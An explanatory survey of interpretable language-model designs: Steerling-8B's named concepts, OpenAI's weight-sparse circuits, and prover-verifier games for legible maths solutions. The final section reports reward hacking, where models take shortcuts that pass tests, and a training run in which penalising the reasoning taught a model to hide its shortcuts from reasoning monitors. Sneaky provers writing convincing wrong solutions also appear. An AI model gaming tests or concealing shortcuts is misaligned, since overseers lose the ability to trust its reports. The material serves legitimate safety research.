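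The contributions add up exactly because of arithmetic, and would do so even with bad concepts. Splitting the hidden state into any three parts, even at random, gives contributions that add up to 5.0. Whether the concepts mean anything depends on training. Because the residual is whatever is left over, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. In normal use, the model therefore produces the same output as it would if the output layer read the hidden state directly. The concepts break down the hidden state without restricting it, so this is not a bottleneck in the original sense.

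The split also starts only after 32 layers of ordinary computation, so it doesn't explain why those layers gave the cuisine concept a strength of 0.8. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* states this limit clearly and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### What training rewards

Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time. Steerling-8B is instead a diffusion model, trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens. It generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time, filling in each block starting with the tokens it predicts most confidently.

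Training lowers the sum of four losses:

- The prediction loss rewards a high probability for the correct hidden token.
- The concept loss rewards the known concepts for matching the labels.
- The reconstruction loss rewards the unknown part for supplying whatever the labelled concepts leave out of the hidden state, which keeps the residual small.
- The independence loss penalises the unknown part for rising and falling together with the known part, so that it doesn't duplicate the named concepts.

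Concept labels apply to a whole chunk, not to particular words, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the model gives "Mediterranean cuisine" strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three hidden tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78.

Training also blanks out random parts of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it, and sometimes replaces the estimated concept strengths with the true labels. Without this replacement, the prediction loss could push extra information into the strengths, which is the leakage found in Koh and colleagues' jointly trained models. The researchers started with the labels alone, reduced them to an even mix with the estimates during the main training run, and phased them out in a shorter run afterwards, called mid-training, because a user's text comes without labels. By the end, only the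 concept loss still tied the strengths to their named concepts.

Training on blanks also helps Guide Labs measure how much a word in the prompt mattered. It compares the word with a blank, which appeared constantly in training. An ordinary left-to-right model isn't trained on blanks, so its response to one may be meaningless.

The model can also retrieve passages from its training text that resemble an output. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes these passages as the training data that "drove the output". The technical report, however, states that the method finds similar passages and doesn't show that they caused the output.

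### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Guide Labs' most important claim is that the penalty for this kind of interpretability doesn't grow with model size. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained small, medium and large models with and without concepts, and described the penalty as a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*.

The technical report describes a bigger experiment on four families of models, left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept step. For each family, the researchers trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets and estimated the lowest loss they could reach with each budget. They then fitted a curve to the four estimates. They conclude that across "three orders of magnitude of compute", concepts add only a small, fixed offset.

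The comparison between plain models and concept models covers less than three orders of magnitude of compute. The budgets for plain models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ calculations, and those for concept models run from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰. Together they span a factor of about 50, and they overlap by only a factor of ten. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no plain counterpart.

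The offset wasn't fixed either. In the fitted lines, each tenfold increase in computing lowered the loss of plain left-to-right models by 13% and that of the concept versions by 15%. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. A web summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* nevertheless describes the lines with and without concepts as having "the same slope".

The smallest models probably make the gap appear to shrink more than it really does, though a shrinking gap would be better for Guide Labs than a constant one. The concept list is equally long at every size, so the concept step accounts for about 89% of the settings in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. As concept models grow, the list takes up a smaller share of their capacity and their loss falls quickly. The researchers explain the steeper slopes the same way.

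Another fit estimates a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. For left-to-right models, the estimated floor is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. The experiment probably can't measure the floor precisely, so this gap is weak evidence that concepts would eventually make a model much better at predicting text. The 90% interval runs from 0.49 to 1.59 for left-to-right models with concepts, and from 0.14 to 2.47 for diffusion models with concepts.

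The fit predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. That helps anyone planning a larger model of this type, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts worsen performance. Measuring that would require training an ordinary model of the same size on the same text. The experiment found no sign that this penalty grows with scale, but it didn't establish that the penalty is constant.

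### How it compares with other models

There is no otherwise identical model without the named concepts, so the closest comparison is with other models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025. Four of the seven benchmarks in the web summary's table appear here. HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, GSM8K has school-level word problems, and MATH has harder math problems.

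| Model | Computing used | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 67.3 |
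| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the other six models' average of 57.8. Guide Labs describes this as within roughly 10% and stresses that the others used far more computing. This is a respectable result for a new design, but Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that test, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, averages ten points more than Steerling-8B, with about twice the computing.

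The gap is wider among the versions that follow instructions, which are closer to what people use. On a partly different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averages 33.6, and the five comparison models average 45.4.

None of this isolates the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differ in their training text and methods. Those differences can change scores substantially. After its main training run, Steerling-8B scored only 29.8 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 14.0 on GSM8K. The researchers blamed a shortage of mathematics and code in the training text, and a schedule that hid too many tokens late in training. Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens, with both problems corrected, raised the scores to 46.4 on MMLU and 44.4 on GSM8K.

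### What bypasses the named concepts

The December 2025 design had no residual, so every prediction had to come from known or unknown concepts. The researchers later compared the two designs on a model about a fifth of Steerling-8B's size. Without the residual, the model's loss was higher throughout training. Its HellaSwag score levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual erased nearly half of the model's gain over guessing. The researchers kept the residual, citing the worse performance without it and their uncertainty about how that gap would grow in a larger model.

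The residual is a side channel, as defined earlier. The researchers measure how much goes through it by adding up the absolute values of each part's contribution to the logit and taking the residual's share of the total. In the "olive" example, that share is 0.6 out of 5.0, or 12%. This is about the average for Steerling-8B after mid-training, down from 15% before.

The remaining 88% includes both known and unknown concepts, and only the known ones have names. A model that relied almost entirely on unknown concepts could score just as well. The technical report gives only the combined figure, so readers can't tell how much of a typical prediction passes through named concepts. The list of concepts is still short enough to read, because after mid-training the model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

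Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of the unknown concepts as new ones that the model discovered. People can try to name such concepts by looking at what activates them. But those names are post hoc explanations, like names for the units of an ordinary network, and the model wasn't trained to make the concepts fit them.

Guide Labs also reports that deleting the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The earlier experiment removed the residual before training, so the two results are compatible. A model may need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards, at least for multiple-choice questions. The small effect is decent evidence that known and unknown concepts together carry most of what those tests require, but it doesn't show their separate contributions either.

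### Steering against simply asking

If a concept helps produce the text, strengthening it should change what the model writes. The researchers tested this by strengthening each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, which they call steering. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

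| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text read much worse. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

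They attribute this to the absence of such interventions in training, so they added four short phases with two new losses during mid-training. One loss rewards a rise in a concept's strength when someone steers toward it, and the other rewards the model for then choosing words typical of the concept. Steering improved to 1.148, still slightly below prompting at 1.156. The real gap may be larger, because the prompting score comes from the model before mid-training, and the later model might respond better to prompts too. In a shorter trial on a mixture heavy in mathematics, steering reached 1.189, again without a new prompting score for comparison.

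Steering in this test also differs from the exact edit in the "olive" example. The researchers add the concept's embedding to the hidden state in several earlier layers, and the layers that follow process the changed state as usual, so simple addition isn't enough to predict the result.

A different drawback of weakening a concept by exact subtraction is that it can make unrelated words more likely. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing" from the logits, the scores of words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose because the concept had been lowering them. Guide Labs now subtracts a concept's contribution only from words whose scores the concept raises.

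### Do the names match what the model uses?

Soon after the model's release, simulus objected in *simulus shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that Guide Labs was using "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The worry is that this training could teach Steerling-8B to display the right labels while something else determines its decisions.

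The three-part split addresses some of this. A known concept's embedding, multiplied by its strength, is part of the sum that produces the logit. Changing the strength while the other two parts stay the same changes the logit by a known amount, so the concepts do have an effect. But the residual and the unknown concepts could still account for most of the logit, and a concept could have an effect that doesn't match its name. The technical report gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, so its name would misdescribe its contribution even though the contribution was computed correctly.

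Guide Labs has two kinds of evidence about the names, one of which is how well the model detects the concepts. The technical report gives a concept loss of 0.002, but this is weak evidence of accurate detection because nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk. In tests, the labelling network assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same 8 in 33,732 chance would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, which is more informative.

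The other evidence is the words that each concept makes more likely. Mistral rated how well these words matched the concept's name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially represent the concept" and "mostly represent" it. This is the best evidence that the names mean something inside the model, because the main training run never directly rewarded concepts for favouring particular words. Mid-training did, but the average was already 3.73 before that. Many concepts could still have words that fit badly, and the score can't show whether a concept's strength carries extra information.

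The technical report doesn't include the shuffling test from the previous section, but running it on a small version of the model could help. With shuffled labels, benchmark scores might hardly change, since the unknown concepts and the residual can make up for useless labels. The 88% figure might hold too, because the reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to fill in whatever the labelled concepts miss. If both results held, neither would be evidence that the model relies on the named concepts for its predictions.

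## Language models trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with almost all of the usual connections missing, so that people could trace the remaining ones and work out after training what each part does. They did not choose any concepts for the models, whereas Guide Labs chose Steerling-8B's concepts before training.

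### Why one neuron responds to several things

The intermediate numbers in a network are often called neurons. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

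Suppose a network has two neurons and has to register three features of a piece of code:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 1 | 0 |
| Bracket | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Loop | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer detects a bracket by multiplying the two neurons' values by −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. The total is 1 for a bracket and −0.5 for either of the other features, so ignoring negative totals gives the right answer. When two features are present, the signal for each drops to 0.5, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. Neither neuron has a single meaning, though, because each responds to at least two features.

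When features share neurons, the network needs fewer neurons but more connections. Here, writing the three features takes five nonzero weights and reading them takes five more. With one neuron per feature, writing and reading would take three weights each. The OpenAI models have many neurons and very few connections, so separate neurons are more efficient for them.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how much sharing can occur. They trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a value for each token. When they compressed these neurons into an ordinary dense layer, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones.

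### Training with most weights at zero

The OpenAI models are transformers, the design behind most language models, and closely resemble GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained them on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by its larger models.

Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps only the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If the limit is two weights per table and the updated weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the model keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

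The limit on nonzero weights starts loose and tightens, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The limit is imposed directly rather than through a penalty in the loss, so there is no λ to balance sparsity against prediction.

The model also allows at most a quarter of the values at each point in a layer to be nonzero for a given token. It has a full table of which token tends to follow which, so it doesn't use its scarce connections to memorise common pairs.

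### Cutting the model down to one task

Even a sparse model does many things at once. To find the part responsible for one of them, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They then gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, or a single number that a layer reads, writes or uses in passing information between tokens. Training adjusts only the switches, to lower

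pruning loss = task loss + k × number of nodes left on

Here k sets how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. The procedure fixes each node that is off at its average value over the training text. The resulting circuit consists of the smallest set of nodes the procedure can find that reaches a target loss, and the nonzero weights connecting them. The usual target was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

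On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

In Python, text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind of mark, so the model should predict `")` after `print("hello` and `')` after `print('hello`.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Before the first layer, one number in this list marks an opening double quote and another marks an opening single quote. Two neurons in the first layer combine these into two new numbers. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it indicates that a quote has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.

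A later layer carries the quote type to the last token using attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The last token has a number called a query, and each earlier token has a key and a value. The larger the product of query and key, the more of that token's value the last token receives. In this circuit, the query is always positive, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the quote type.

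Suppose, for example, that the product is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at three other tokens. Attention converts these products into shares by raising e to the power of each product and dividing each result by their sum, so the opening quote gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3), or 99%. If the value is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the last token receives 0.99 or −0.99. A positive number raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

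The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, whereas each component in an ordinary network would have thousands. A person could therefore plausibly find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task beforehand.

Other tasks were messier, and the researchers could only partly explain the circuit for one that requires remembering whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. They interpreted three circuits in all, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

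### Does the model really work this way?

When Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. The circuit was also necessary, because fixing only its nodes severely damaged performance.

Pruning searches for nodes that pass the sufficiency test, so a pass is partly guaranteed. A prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence, and the researchers derived one from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside another list. Two brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.025 among 80, so the model should make mistakes on long lists.

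It did, even without pruning. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment also made the model close a simple list with two brackets. The attack worked on dense models of similar ability as well.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on short stories and mostly confirmed its result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

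Drori then found that pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect how the model works. One test task was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned using only sentences that paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched Leo's gender or the one opposite to Mia's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits that met the target gave it a probability near zero, so those circuits used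 a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on.

Part of the problem may be Drori's choice to set removed nodes to zero rather than to their average. This gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. But Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits also fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires that an "irrelevant" node can be replaced by any value it takes elsewhere in the training text, not just by its average.

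Drori attributes the problem to the pruning rather than the sparse training. The long-list prediction is good evidence for the bracket circuit because it held in the complete model. The 16-fold figure is harder to interpret because it compares the smallest circuits that pruning can find, which may be smaller than the mechanisms the models use.

### What sparsity costs

The researchers limited models to 14.8, 7.4, 3.7, 1.9 or 0.9 million nonzero weights. With the total number of weights held constant, each tighter limit made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Their graph of the results covers losses from about 0.9 to 1.3 and circuits from about 500 to 4,000 connections. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.3 to 27%. These two losses are the ends of the graph's range, and the graph also includes models of different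 total size, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of sparsity alone.

Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller. The model has more places to put its connections and fewer connections per neuron. However, the researchers could not keep this up beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The largest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Most of their weights are zero, but current chips can't easily take advantage of that. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on everything else. Zeros scattered at random break up the blocks, so it is usually faster to multiply the zeros than to skip them.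 Many neurons also stop responding during training, which wastes more computing power.

Better software could narrow the efficiency gap between sparse models of this kind and dense ones, but Gao and colleagues think it can never be closed. They rule out using the method to train a leading model. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the project, calls the expense of training a "terrible cost" and says he accepts the downside of having to train new models to get clean circuits.

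Limiting the number of active neurons, rather than connections, may be a more efficient way to get neurons with clear meanings. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a curve to results from 35 small models. According to the curve, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider would compensate. They also had a language model describe what activates each neuron, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as that dense model. All the models had five layers and were trained on very simple stories, so the increases in loss and width could be different for a general-purpose model.

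### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Because sparse models need so much computing power, the OpenAI researchers also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one and linked the two at every stage with "bridges", which convert the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's and back.

Training rewards accurate translation. It also combines the two models, so that one starts the computation and the other finishes it, and rewards the combination for giving the same output as the dense model alone. The aim is for the sparse model to match the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

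To test the link, the researchers took a sentence with a double quote and changed the sparse model's quote-type number to the value for a single quote. They translated that change into the dense model, and its probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

The tests covered two hand-picked numbers in small models. They show that the translated changes affect the dense model roughly as intended, but they don't show that it uses the same circuit. Used this way, the sparse model is also only a post hoc explanation of the dense one.

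### Has the method reached larger models?

Other researchers have trained weight-sparse models, but these are much smaller than Steerling-8B. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million weights that predict steps in computer-checked proofs. At least one in 10 of their weights is nonzero, compared with as few as one in 1,000 in OpenAI's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still lists scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open challenge.

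A related method restricts attention instead and has been used on a model with seven billion weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models to use as few links between tokens as possible without exceeding a set loss. OLMo-7B, an openly available language model, ended up using 0.44% of its possible links, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. In tests on particular tasks, the circuits had up to 100 times fewer connections between components.

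This method loses far less performance than weight sparsity does, but it also explains less. It shows which tokens exchange information, while the weights inside each layer remain dense and its neurons can still mix unrelated features. Removing weights from a model after training doesn't necessarily make it easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

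### Working out the meanings afterwards

Weight sparsity doesn't require a complete list of concepts, but researchers have to name the nodes after training. They chose the label "quote detector", for example, after looking at what activates a node. The researchers found that some nodes kept the same meaning across the whole training text and others didn't, so a label that fits one task may not fit everywhere.

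Each circuit takes a day's work, which is too slow for a whole model, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated part of the work. They switched off one weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

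They then tested the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else should undo at most 25%. A rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Weights at zero | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | about 99% | 15.0% |
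| Drori's sparse story model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | none | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same design, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity helps. Most nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Some may have a meaning that the rules can't express, because a rule can refer only to nearby words and not, for example, to whether a phrase describes a person. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

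The circuits people most want to understand are probably much larger than the ones above. Commenting on Leo Gao's announcement of the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and acknowledge that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

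## Rewarding written reasoning that a checker can follow

Tracing a circuit is slow partly because someone has to work out what each number in it means. Language models can also produce intermediate steps in words. Before answering a maths question, a model can write out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the working is a representation that helps produce the answer. Training can reward the model for making this working readable.

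Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors.

### When only the answer earns a reward

Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

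The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model had written them. With solutions from the model trained only for correctness, they were slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on questions that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

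### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The verifier stands in for a human reader, who may also be less capable than the prover.

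The prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that get a high score from the verifier. A sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that get a high score, which exposes the verifier's weaknesses.

Ideally, the helpful prover would always be right and always convince the verifier, and no sneaky prover of the same type could get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, exactly when both conditions hold. The proof allows the prover to be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that training a real network will reach that equilibrium.

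Training alternates between the two models. In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem:

verifier loss = −log σ(score of correct solution − score of wrong solution)

If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the loss is 0.37. Widening the gap to 3 points lowers the loss to 0.05. The prover then trains against this verifier, with its role chosen at random for each problem. In the next round, both models go back to their original settings, but the new verifier also trains on labelled solutions from the earlier provers, including those that fooled the previous verifier.

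### One problem, four solutions

The reward that worked best compares each solution's score with the average for several solutions to the same problem:

reward = a × (score − average score), if the score is above average

reward = −1, otherwise

Here a is 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions these invented scores, with an average of 0.8:

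| Solution | Score | Score − average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Correct but confusing | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Obviously wrong | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct but confusing solution than for a wrong but convincing one. This violates the proof's condition that every solution that suits the prover's role must get a higher reward than every solution that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues violated it deliberately to prioritise convincingness. They also tried a reward that prioritised correctness, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without learning to find mistakes.

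OpenAI gives an example of how the sneaky solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set out the steps correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in that version is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

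### What the game achieved

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The two roles share one network, which could have caused part of the slowdown, so the researchers also trained separate sneaky provers as attackers. These took longer against later verifiers too. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for several more rounds.

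Training went badly when the verifier was far smaller than the prover and also when it was the same size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

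People benefited too, although the reward used no human judgement. The contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, and by the end they did about as well as they did with the starting model's solutions. The game therefore left solutions about as legible as they were at the start, while their accuracy rose.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to check is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. All the experiments used one set of fairly easy problems with known answers, which the method needs for training.

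### The legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved on the starting model half as much as the correctness-only model did. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model, a difference of about 20 percentage points. ProtoPNet and the knee X-ray model lost far less accuracy.

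Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the tax, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They propose dividing the work between two models. The first would reason in whatever way gives the most correct answers, and the second would turn that reasoning into a solution that people can check.

Kim and Lee built a system like this from small open models. They trained a solver for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator plays a similar game against a verifier, but its main role is to argue for the solver's answer, even when that answer is wrong. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

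| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax nearly disappeared, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But the advantage over the single prover is probably smaller than that prover's 22.3% accuracy suggests. Kim and Lee didn't let it reason before writing its solution, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They saw the translated text become shorter and more structured, but they didn't test it on people, and nobody has measured whether readers find more errors in it.

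Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver. This is much weaker than the sense used so far, since very different lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The translator writes its text after the solver has chosen the answer, so the text is a post hoc explanation.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at it. The difference may not matter for a maths problem, because a valid derivation shows that the answer is correct however the model found it. But an applicant refused a loan needs to know what led the bank's model to that decision, and a well-argued letter that reaches the same decision doesn't give her that.

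### When the reward changes only the explanation

Checking solutions against known answers limits how far the prover's text can drift from the truth. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone. With enough training, the share of correct solutions fell below 20%, because the prover had found wrong solutions that scored well. Further rounds generally delayed this collapse, and with some of the larger verifiers they eventually prevented it for the full 8,000 steps.

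A reward for good reasoning can fail in a similar way when a model has some undesirable habit. Suppose a model writes computer programs and earns 1 point whenever a program passes its tests. It can do the task properly, or it can take a shortcut that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted. The designer can subtract half a point when the written reasoning mentions a shortcut, or when the program itself contains one. With invented pass rates, the average rewards are:

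| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty on the reasoning | Penalty on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. The designer can make honest work the most rewarding option by penalising the shortcut itself, but this requires a way to detect shortcuts in the programs themselves.

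Google saw this happen in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

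During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. Someone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

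In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, though there was only one run of each kind. The quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it is not evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase.

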